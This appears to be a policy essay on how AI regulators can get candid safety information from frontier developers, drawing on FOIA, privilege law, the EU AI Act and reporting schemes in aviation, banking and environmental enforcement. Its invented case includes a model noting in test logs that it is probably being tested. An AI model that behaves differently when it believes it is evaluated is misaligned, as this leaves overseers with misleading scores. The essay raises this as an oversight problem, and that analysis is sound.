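Exemption 4 covers only commercial or financial information. Varadarajan (2024), in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, describes how courts have begun to apply the word "commercial" more strictly since 2019. In a 2023 case about the companies that supplied a drug for federal executions, the D.C. Circuit held that the information itself must concern trade or profit, and that the risk a company would lose business from bad publicity is not enough. A district court had earlier refused to treat a carmaker's internal analysis of misconduct as commercial.

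A test score for a model that a company is about to sell would probably count. A remark that the model had deceived its developers, or that staff had ignored a safety procedure, is less certain to count, although the nuclear institute's safety reports did in 1992. Officials most need this kind of information, which the company would also most want to hide.

According to the Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4, the exemption does not cover information that the government generates itself, although it can cover an official's summary of what a company said. The "23/50" in the official's note came from the evaluator. If the official's team later ran the same tasks and the model solved 32, the government would have generated that result itself, and the official would need another exemption to withhold it, such as the one for classified information or internal deliberations.

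Since 2016, an agency that withholds a record must also foresee actual harm from its release, unless another law forbids disclosure. *Amara Emuwa v. DHS* sets out this requirement, which did not apply to the newspaper's older request. The requirement has not yet led to the release of many files. The Second Circuit (2022) applied it to a drug company's application for approval and still let the government withhold the disputed passages, though the agencies had released more than 45,000 pages.

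Exemption 4 also allows an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. In the food-stamp case, the Department of Agriculture lost in the district court and chose not to appeal, so a trade association had to take over the case to keep the shops' figures confidential. A developer in the same position would have to defend its own secrets in public litigation against a journalist.

Britain's AISI belongs to a government department, so people can request information from it under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. It can refuse to release information a company gave it in confidence if the company could successfully sue over the disclosure, but a strong public interest in disclosure can defeat such a claim.

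### Courts, legislators and allies

A FOIA exemption does not protect records from a court order. If someone used the invented model in an attack and the victims sued, their lawyers could demand the test logs from the company and try to subpoena the official's note. The company could ask the judge to keep the documents out of the public record, but the victims' lawyers would still read them.

Legal privilege normally keeps a company's exchanges with its lawyers out of a lawsuit. A company that shows those exchanges to the government usually loses the privilege against everyone else too. Qwest, a telephone company under investigation, gave federal agencies more than 220,000 pages of privileged documents under confidentiality agreements. In 2006, a federal appeals court refused to let Qwest withhold those documents from shareholders who were suing it.

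Ordinary test logs are not privileged, so a company gives up no privilege by sharing them. It would be more reluctant to share a lawyer's memo on whether nine near-misses put the model over the company's threshold, because doing so could waive privilege. Officials may therefore receive the evidence without the company's frankest assessment of it.

Trade secrets are also at risk, because courts ask whether the owner took reasonable steps to keep them secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker could have a claim for compensation if the government disclosed data submitted while the law promised secrecy, but not for data submitted when the law made no such promise.

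Agencies find it harder to withhold information from legislators than from litigants. FOIA gives them no authority to withhold information from Congress. They can ask a committee to keep a document private, but the committee may refuse. The emails about the Medicare breach, for example, reached the Australian parliament and the press within three months.

Sharing information with foreign partners brings different risks. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that the two institutes could by default share evaluation standards, definitions of incidents and lessons about running an institute with their counterparts abroad, but should decide case by case whether to share test results for models already on the market. Thurnherr advises against sharing by default results for unreleased models, access to those models, or details of how companies build them,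 though the institutes might share some of this with a close ally.

Thurnherr's main reason is that every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and a company that loses trust can withhold information that the institute would not know to ask for. Attackers could also use leaked test methods to get dangerous help from a model. Under this scheme, the official could tell his foreign counterparts that short time limits make hacking tests understate what models can do, but he would not tell them which model he learned this from. Whatever he shares will be subject to the recipient country's rules on public records, courts and parliament, so he can pass on an American promise but cannot enforce it abroad.

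### Article 78 of the AI Act

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn in their work, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it against hackers and must delete it when they no longer need it. Because the confidentiality duty covers what officials learn in their work, it should apply to conversations as well as formal replies.

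The article still lets the Commission and the member states exchange information and issue warnings, so what a developer tells the Commission can lawfully reach national officials. They may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. Separate rules give the public a right to request EU documents. The Commission can refuse to release them to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

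The largest gap in protection concerns how regulators use what developers tell them. Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects developers fairly well against their rivals by restricting whom officials may tell. It gives them hardly any protection against the regulator, because it does not stop the AI Office from relying on what a developer has said when investigating that developer.

### An American statute that closed the gaps

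Congress has closed most of these gaps for one kind of information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a server that hackers are using or a description of a newly discovered software flaw. To qualify, a company must first remove personal details unrelated to the threat, and it must generally use the Department of Homeland Security's system to share with the government.

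| Who might use the information | Ordinary American law | The 2015 act |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | No general bar on using it against the company | May not use it to regulate the company's lawful activities, though it can inform rules on cybersecurity |
| Prosecutors | No general bar | May use it only for listed purposes, such as preventing deaths or prosecuting fraud and espionage |
| Journalists | The agency may withhold it if an exemption applies | The agency must withhold it |
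| People suing the company | Sharing privileged material usually ends the privilege | Sharing does not end it, and nobody can sue over the sharing itself |
| Competition authorities | Exchanges between rivals can break antitrust law | An exemption covers exchanges about cyber threats |

Legal protection was not enough to sustain information-sharing under this act. In September 2024, the department's inspector general reported that participation in its automated sharing system had fallen to the lowest level since 2017. The number of indicators shared through the system had dropped by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The act's protections were the same in 2022 as in 2020, so they cannot explain the fall. The inspector general partly blamed the lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

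The figures cover one automated system, and companies may have kept sharing by phone or through industry groups. Many indicators may also be stale or duplicated, so a large number of them is not necessarily useful. Still, companies with every protection in the table stopped contributing, which suggests they were getting too little in return. The FDA had a similar experience with its safe harbour for genetic data.

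The act is also temporary. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, during a government shutdown. Congress revived it six weeks later until 30 January 2026, then extended it to 30 September 2026. Anyone relying on it for sharing after that date needs to check whether Congress has renewed it again. Information shared while the act was in force keeps its protection after a lapse. But a company's lawyers need to know the rules before they approve a sharing programme, and short extensions make it hard to plan a year ahead.

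It is hard to tell from the lapse whether companies need legal protection to share information, because much of the government's cybersecurity staff was on forced leave at the time. Any drop in sharing during those weeks could have been due to the loss of protection or the absence of staff.

The act's definitions are a further problem for AI developers. A method that hackers use to steal a model's weights is a cyber threat indicator, and a jailbreak may be one. An evaluator's suspicion that her company's own model could solve nine more hacking tasks probably isn't, and a finding about biological weapons almost certainly isn't. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2026 that ambiguity about what companies can share may undermine information-sharing, and it called for clearer frameworks and protections. Its members had to build legal arrangements that protected their intellectual property and complied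 with antitrust law even to share information among themselves. Their agreement covers only vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements at member companies but has not described them in enough detail for outsiders to check.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 people from industry, government and research for *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Those consulted ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among measures to make AI more secure, but only sixth for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that some of its contributors work for companies that sell AI security services.

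### What secrecy costs the public

Each of these protections also keeps information from the public. The newspaper in the food-stamp case was looking into possible fraud. Varadarajan gives other examples of information that journalists and campaigners have sought from agencies, including the documents Boeing submitted to get its 737 Max back in the air after two crashes. If the hypothetical official knew in advance that the model could probably solve 32 tasks and did nothing, promising the company confidentiality would also hide his own mistake.

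Regular private contact also makes regulatory capture easier. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* distinguishes several ways this happens. Officials may hope for a job in the industry, or defer to people they like and admire. They may also depend on companies for their facts, and a company can then mislead them by choosing which true things to share. Candour does not fully prevent this, because an official who has just heard a company disclose something damaging about itself may trust the company too much on the next subject.

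The evidence on regulators who move to industry jobs is mixed. von Knebel cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, but also evidence that commissioners who later joined the industry became more supportive of it in their final year in office. Agencies with little money and few experts, such as the American testing centre, are the most vulnerable because they cannot check what companies tell them.

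Large companies gain most from informal access because they can afford staff in Washington, London and Brussels who know whom to call. A small developer or a university laboratory may not hear that officials are reconsidering a test. When the European Union convened an expert group to write ethical guidelines for AI, only four of its 52 members were ethicists. The group removed proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, and industry representatives welcomed the result as a "positive vision". Outsiders could criticise this because they knew who was in the group, which they would not know if officials had consulted companies by phone.

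### Meeting logs, delayed summaries and independent review

Governments could publish a log of meetings with the date, the company and a general subject. This would show whether officials hear from only two or three developers. Developers would be almost as candid if entries were routine, but rivals and reporters would take a sudden run of meetings about biology shortly before a launch as a sign that something was wrong. Publishing the log every three months would reduce this problem. The log would also have to include working-level calls, or the important conversations would move to those calls.

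A log does not show what difference the meetings made. Von Knebel writes that two Peruvian regulators publish a table of the comments they received on a draft rule, with their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. A testing body could do something similar without naming its sources. For instance, it could announce that it had lengthened the time limit in its hacking tests because the old one made models look weaker than they were. This would hardly make developers less candid, and it would let outside experts object if the reason was bad.

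The public would learn more from summaries of the conversations themselves, but these would also carry more risk for companies, since readers could often guess which company a summary described. Delaying publication reduces the risk from rivals, because a year-old score has little commercial value once newer models are on sale. It helps less with lawsuits, which can begin years after the events. A delay of three to five years, which Coglianese and colleagues suggested for contacts in other industries, would be safer for companies, but by then the officials responsible might have left and it would be too late to correct the decision.

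An American agency would also have to word its publication plans carefully, because the Department of Justice warns that information loses its confidential character if the agency told the company beforehand that it would be published. A promise to publish "what companies tell us" after a year might therefore let a journalist obtain the information immediately. The agency would do better to promise to publish its own summary and to state that the underlying information stays confidential.

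Independent reviewers could read the confidential material and publish only their conclusions, as the inspector general did with the cybersecurity system. They could compare officials' notes with what the companies later published, and check whether anyone acted on a warning. The loss of candour should be small if the reviewers have to obey the same use restrictions as the officials, but much larger if they can refer a company to enforcement staff. The public would have to trust the reviewers' judgement, so they should not come from the testing body or the companies. They could not review a phone call that nobody wrote down, but if an official keeps a good note for them, a court can order the official to produce it.

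## Whether consultation can be required without losing candour

The hypothetical evaluator called the official because she wanted to and her employer let her. A legislature that valued such calls might not want them to depend on an evaluator's willingness or an employer's permission, and could pass a law requiring developers to consult. Such a law could impose up to five separate duties, some much easier to enforce than others.

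| Duty | How officials would notice a breach | What they would learn in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Attend a meeting | Nobody comes | Nothing certain, since the company might send a lawyer |
| Cover set topics | The company skips part of the agenda | The score of 23, if test results are on the agenda |
| Answer questions truthfully | A log or a witness contradicts the answer | The suspicion about the nine failures, if somebody asks |
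| Produce records | A file they know about is missing | The logs, if they know to request them |
| Volunteer what nobody asked about | Usually only if the facts come out later | Everything relevant, if the company obeys |

A duty to cover set topics adds little to a reporting law, because the company can prepare its answers as carefully as it would fill in a form. A duty to answer truthfully is more powerful because officials can ask open questions. If they ask at every meeting whether anyone on the team thinks a score is too low, a company that wants to hide the nine failures has to lie rather than just keep quiet. It could still send someone who had not read the logs, so the law could require the people who ran the tests to attend, or the company to ask them before it answers.

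Open questions have limits too. An official who asks about low scores will hear about the nine failures but may not hear about something odd that happened in training, which only the fifth duty covers.

### A duty to volunteer

British financial firms already have a duty to volunteer information. Principle 11 of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires a firm to be open and cooperative with its regulators, and to disclose "anything relating to the firm of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice". The firm has to work out for itself what that includes.

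In early 2010, the insurer Prudential was secretly planning to buy AIA, an Asian rival, for $35.5 billion. At a meeting that February, officials from the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, asked about its plans for growth in Asia and for raising capital, and Prudential did not mention the deal. The regulator learned of it after the press did, and in 2013 it fined the group £30 million for failing to disclose it.

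A later case is closer to the evaluator's position because it concerned a suspicion. In early 2007, Bank of Scotland began to suspect fraud at its office in Reading but did not tell the regulator everything it knew until July 2009. The FCA fined the bank £45.5 million in 2019, two years after a court jailed six people over the fraud.

These cases show that a law can punish a company for failing to volunteer information, even if the company has not proved it. But the punishment can be slow. Bank of Scotland paid its fine twelve years after its suspicions began, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before then. In both cases the facts came out through a leak or a criminal investigation, whereas the evaluator's suspicion might never come out. Financial firms also need the FCA's permission to operate, which gives them a strong reason to keep its trust. No American or European regulator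 has that power over AI developers.

Principle 11 is an example of principle-based regulation, in which the law sets a broad aim and leaves the details open. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with this approach for frontier AI, under close oversight, because officials do not yet know enough to write good detailed rules. That reasoning applies well to consultation, where the main difficulty is that officials don't know what to ask. But the paper also notes that principles give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce. A developer unsure what a regulator would "reasonably expect" might route every contact through its compliance department, which would stop the evaluator from calling freely.

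### The argument against compulsion

The fear that compulsion would destroy candour rests on four premises:

1. The most useful things officials learn from consultation are things that people volunteer.
2. Officials usually cannot tell when a company has failed to volunteer something, so a duty to volunteer is hard to enforce.
3. A legal duty to speak makes speaking more costly, because the company has to treat every remark as a possible breach of the law.
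4. The information lost as a result is worth more than the information the duty brings in.

The first premise is only partly true. The evaluator volunteered her suspicion, but the official could not have checked it without the logs, and a law can compel their disclosure. The second premise is largely right, as the British cases suggest, though open-ended questions and officials' own tests would expose some omissions.

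Whether a government should require consultation depends partly on how much companies already share. If a company volunteers nothing, the government gains from whatever it can compel. But developers that already talk freely might respond to a legal duty by saying only what the law demands. A government with two frank developers and ten silent ones could therefore reasonably decide differently from one that already hears from nearly all of them.

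The argument depends on its third premise, which combines two things that a law can separate, the duty to speak and the harm that follows from speaking. Suppose a company expects a benefit of $1 million from telling officials about a problem, mostly in advice and goodwill, and a cost of $5 million from what officials might do with the information. It keeps quiet. Now suppose a new law sets a $30 million fine for silence, and officials have a 10% chance of discovering it. Silence then has an expected cost of $3 million, but legal review adds $1 million to the cost of speaking, so the company still does better by keeping quiet. Restricting how officials can use the information would lower the cost of speaking by $3 million, which is enough to make speaking the better choice.

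| Law | Reasons to speak ($ million) | Cost of speaking ($ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty, no restriction | 1 | 5 | Silence |
| Duty only | 4 | 6 | Silence |
| Use restriction only | 1 | 2 | Silence |
| Duty and use restriction | 4 | 3 | The company speaks |

With these invented figures, the duty leaves the company worse off if it speaks, as in the third premise, but also worse off if it keeps quiet. Combined with a use restriction, the duty changes the company's decision, which neither measure does alone. If officials have less than about a 7% chance of discovering what the company withholds, it keeps quiet even with both measures in place. Their chance might well be lower than that when one evaluator has mentioned a suspicion only to her manager.

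### Danish air traffic controllers

Denmark made it mandatory to report aviation incidents and, at the same time, introduced protection for those who reported them. Its earlier scheme was voluntary and did not protect reports from the press or prosecutors. In 1997, freedom of information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal what some reports contained. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors. By 2000, people throughout Danish aviation were worried that incidents in which aircraft came too close together were going unreported because controllers feared punishment for their part in them.

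Denmark's parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), controllers, pilots and mechanics must report listed kinds of incident, and can be fined if they don't. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is safe from prosecution and from discipline by their employer. This protection does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or drug and alcohol abuse. Freedom of information law no longer applies to the reports, and anyone who breaks their confidentiality commits an offence.

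The rules also make it safer for a controller to report his own mistake than to stay silent. If a pilot reports it, the controller keeps his immunity only by reporting it too, and he cannot know whether the pilot will do so.

Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports from controllers in the first year of the new law, up from 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) by GAIN, an international network of aviation bodies. That comparison greatly exaggerates the change in candour, because the law also required reports of many lesser incidents. Losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, give a fairer comparison. Reports of these rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, roughly threefold. Controllers often caused such incidents themselves, so many of the extra reports were probably admissions of error.

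Pilots also reported more. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international aviation conference, puts the increase in flight reports at over 75%. The authority was still averaging about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year in 2007, so the rise was not just a brief response to a new law.

Officials also used what they learned. Christensen reports that they traced most runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission, to leisure flights at one airport with a complicated layout. After a safety campaign, recorded incursions in private flying fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. Less reporting could explain some of that fall, but the total number of reports shows no sign that reporting collapsed.

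The Danish evidence contradicts the strong version of the third premise, since people under a legal duty to report were more willing to admit mistakes than they had been without one. But it does not show that the duty caused the improvement, because immunity and confidentiality were introduced with it, and Naviair also set up an investigation department that told controllers what had come of their reports. NASA's scheme attracts large numbers of reports with similar protection and no duty, so the protection may explain most of the improvement in Denmark.

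A Dutch case also suggests how much protection matters. In 1998, a Delta airliner had to abandon its take-off in Amsterdam because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, which found them partly to blame. Even though the court did not punish them, reports from Dutch controllers then fell by half, according to Moxon in *Flight International*.

The European Union adopted an approach similar to Denmark's for its member states in 2003. Under the directive (European Union, 2003), the sole aim of reporting is to prevent accidents, not to attribute blame or liability.

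An air traffic controller reports his own error and mainly fears for his licence, and the state gives up little by not punishing him. A developer has a product launch at stake, and its evaluator needs her employer's cooperation to speak at all. Danish law also lists what people must report, and radar or another crew will often have recorded the same event. The Danish scheme shows that a duty to report can produce unfavourable information, but it provides little evidence about whether people would report suspicions or things that no list mentions.

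### Bank examiners

Bank examination is closer to AI consultation because companies have to explain themselves to officials who can punish them. American banks must normally let government examiners in every 12 to 18 months and show them any record they ask for, and obstructing the examiners is a crime. At the largest banks, examiners work on site all year.

The courts protect these exchanges from outsiders. In 1992, when shareholders suing a bank sought its regulators' documents, the D.C. Circuit recognised a bank examination privilege. It reasoned that supervision depends on continual, frank communication between a bank and its regulator, which would suffer if either side feared that others would read it. The privilege belongs to the regulator and covers opinions and recommendations but generally not plain facts, and a judge can override it for a good enough reason. Since 2006, banks have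 also been able to show supervisors confidential legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from people suing them.

None of this protects a bank from its own examiner, who can use whatever he hears, but banks have other reasons to be frank with him. He can read the loan files, so hiding a bad loan is risky, and he will be back next year. He also usually responds to a problem by privately telling the bank to fix it, and reserves public penalties for more serious cases. A developer might accept compulsory talks on similar terms if it expected most problems to end in a private instruction.

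There is some evidence that officials learn useful things this way. *Is Bank Supervision Central to Monetary Policy?* (Peek, Rosengren and Tootell, 1999) found that the confidential ratings American examiners gave to banks could have improved the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of unemployment and inflation. The examiners knew something about the economy that the forecasters, who had plenty of public data, did not. But the ratings combined records that banks had to produce, examiners' own judgement and whatever bankers told them, so the study cannot show how much candour contributed, and it may mainly be evidence that requiring banks to produce records is useful.

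Examiners do not always act on what they know. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's problems and did not act forcefully enough on those they identified.

AI officials would find bank supervision harder to copy than its legal rules suggest. Bank examiners have had generations to learn what a healthy loan book looks like, and banks keep accounts in standard forms. Frontier developers design many of their own tests, and a government tester may not know what a complete set of logs would contain. The tester therefore has to rely more on the developer's explanation, and the developer has less reason to fear that the tester will discover anything it withholds.

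### Confessions under pressure

An American environmental policy provides evidence on whether enforcement makes companies more open. Since 1995, a company that discovers its own breach of environmental law, tells the EPA promptly and corrects it can avoid most or all of the punitive part of its fine. Using data on companies that used this policy, Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that a plant was more likely to report itself if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against it, and also if it had immunity from prosecution for what it disclosed. Pressure and protection both made disclosure more likely, as they do in the invented table above.

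The evidence on pressure is mixed. Research from 2006 on the same policy found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions made disclosure more likely. Any extra disclosures may not have been very useful anyway. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed with those the EPA found itself, and concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. A company under scrutiny can look cooperative by reporting late paperwork while not reporting a serious leak.

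Scrutiny may be more useful than threats. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes a later study by Short and Toffel, in which companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely, while explicit threats mattered less. This is an argument for giving AI regulators the staff and model access to find problems themselves before giving them the power to impose larger fines. Developers would then have more reason to mention a weakness that regulators were likely to find anyway.

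### The grave discovery

If the evaluator tells an official that her model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, he cannot agree to ignore it to keep companies candid in future. Even if he promised to ignore such findings, no sensible company would believe him, because his superiors would overrule him within hours.

The older schemes don't make this promise. Denmark excludes accidents and gross negligence, and the EPA's policy excludes violations that cause serious harm. In aviation, such exceptions probably affect few reports. James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, wrote in his foreword to the GAIN roadmap that organisations judge only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. In AI, officials most need to hear about the gravest discoveries, and an exception for these would leave the most important reports unprotected.

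A badly worded exception can also deter people from reporting ordinary problems. New Zealand generally bars prosecutors from using compulsory aviation reports, but not if the person caused "unnecessary danger". Almost any serious mistake in the air could fit that description. According to GAIN, the aviation authority tried to apply the exception only to recklessness, but believed many people still hesitated to report because the law itself had not changed.

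Governments can spare people punishment for what they report and still act on it to protect the public. A Danish air traffic controller who reports a serious mistake is safe from punishment, but his employer may retrain him or take him off duty if he is no longer competent. This protection helps an AI developer much less, because protecting the public may mean delaying its model's release. California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million. If a three-week delay would cost a company $60 million, a promise to waive that fine will hardly affect whether it discloses a problem.

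Officials therefore cannot spare a company all the consequences of a grave disclosure, but they can make those consequences more predictable. They could define a short list of dangers that would end the protection, such as a confirmed ability to help novices make a biological weapon, and publish the steps that would follow. The first step might be to rerun the test jointly within a few days and delay the release only if the rerun confirmed the danger. Officials could also promise that a company that came forward would face no harsher safeguards than if they had discovered the problem themselves, and that a company that concealed a danger would face a heavy penalty in addition to the safeguards.

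A company that had confirmed a grave danger might still keep quiet and hope that nothing happened. But it would have reasons to speak apart from the published steps, since it could be ruined if someone used the model in an attack and its records showed that it had known of the danger. The steps would probably have more effect on a company with an early warning, because they would help it judge the risk of mentioning a result that might turn out to be nothing.

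### Four designs for a consultation law

The invented case can show how four possible laws would differ. The company now plans to release its model in two weeks, and its evaluator has three pieces of information that officials would want to hear. The first, which is unfavourable, is that the score rose from 12 to 23 after her team repaired a tool. The second is her suspicion about the nine failures. If she is right, the total would rise to 32, putting the model over the company's threshold. The third, which nobody has asked about, is that the model wrote in four of the logs that it was probably being tested. If it behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, all of its scores may be misleading.

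**A duty to meet, with use restrictions.** The company must send the people who ran the tests to a monthly meeting with the regulator, which is not allowed to use what they say as evidence for a fine. Test scores are on the agenda, so the evaluator gives both numbers and explains the repair. She can also mention the nine failures without adding to the case for a fine. But her managers may tell her to keep to the agenda, because they know that the regulator would want a rerun before the release if it heard about the failures, and the restriction does not prevent that. The four logs could come up if the conversation goes beyond the agenda.

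A broad restriction would also let a company shield itself by mentioning every problem at the meeting, while a narrow one would give it less reason to talk.

One option is to separate the body that listens from the one that enforces. The company must send its evaluators to a government testing body, which tells the regulator whether they came but not what they said, unless the testing body learns of one of the listed grave dangers. GAIN describes a similar separation within the British aviation authority, where the department that processed incident reports had no responsibility for regulating companies or individuals.

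The evaluator is most likely to mention all three things here, because she is talking to people who do the same work and cannot fine her employer. The testers can rerun the nine tasks on their own copy of the model instead of relying on her suspicion. If the model solves 32, they can urge the company to strengthen its safeguards. But the company's threshold may fall well below the danger level on the government's list. The testers might then see the model released, knowing that the regulator has seen only the score of 23. If someone later used the model in an attack, legislators would ask why one part of the government had kept this from another, and the separation might not last.

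The separation also has to exist in practice. A company would have little reason to trust it if the testers reported to a political office, as some at the American centre now may, or expected their next job to be at the regulator.

Under a minimum reporting rule, the company must send the regulator a short formal report on every set of tests, with all the scores it obtained, the time limits and the changes it made between attempts. Anything else, including talks, remains voluntary. Officials receive both scores even if the company declines to talk. If the report must also state how many failed attempts ended because time ran out, that figure will direct officials to the nine tasks without requiring anyone to put a suspicion in writing.

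The regulator would still learn of the evaluator's suspicion and the four logs only through a phone call. She may find that call easier to make, because the report already contains the most awkward number and she only has to explain it. But her employer could also tell her that the report is enough. The AI Act similarly combines binding requests with structured dialogue, though the Commission can use what it hears in the dialogue. Requiring the report would also give companies a reason to run fewer tests, so the law would need to set a minimum.

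*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, recommends a similar division for incidents. The report, whose co-authors include insurers and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, proposes compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database for the rest, modelled on NASA's scheme. Anonymity would work better for incidents at the many businesses that use AI than for test results from a handful of developers, whom officials could easily identify.

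The law punishes a company only for lying to officials or hiding things from them, never for what its tests show or for a safeguard that turns out to be inadequate. If the official asks whether 23 is too low, the evaluator has to tell him about the nine failures, but the company has less to fear from the answer because a bad result is no longer an offence.

If he does not ask, the result depends on what "concealment" means. If it covers only active hiding, such as deleting logs, the company can lawfully say nothing. If it includes silence about anything important, the law creates another duty like Principle 11, and the company's lawyers will want to decide what is important. This design would also remove a public protection. California's law currently allows the state to fine a developer for breaking its own published safety framework, but under this design the developer would face no penalty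 as long as it was honest about doing so.

| Design | The rise from 12 to 23 | The suspicion about nine tasks | The four logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to meet, with use restrictions | Likely to come out | Possible, if managers allow it | Possible |
| Separate listener and enforcer | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Minimum report, voluntary talks | Almost certain | Partly, through the form | Only if the company calls |
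| Penalties only for falsehood and concealment | If someone asks | If someone asks | Unlikely, unless silence counts as concealment |

These are predictions, since no government has tried any of the four on AI developers in this form. The evaluator would be most candid with the separate listener, but the regulator would learn the least. The minimum report would have the opposite effect. It is also the least risky if the argument against compulsion is right, because the voluntary calls could continue as before.

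A legislature could combine the two by requiring developers to send their scores to the regulator and their evaluators to the testing body, and it could punish lies to either. The testing body could then suggest better questions for the form without saying which company had prompted them. After hearing about the four logs, for example, it could propose that every developer report how often its model mentions being tested.

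All four designs would also need to protect the evaluator. Even if her employer cannot lawfully keep her out of a meeting, it can still make clear what it would like her to leave out. The law could forbid companies from punishing staff for answering officials honestly, and could let officials speak to evaluators without a manager in the room.
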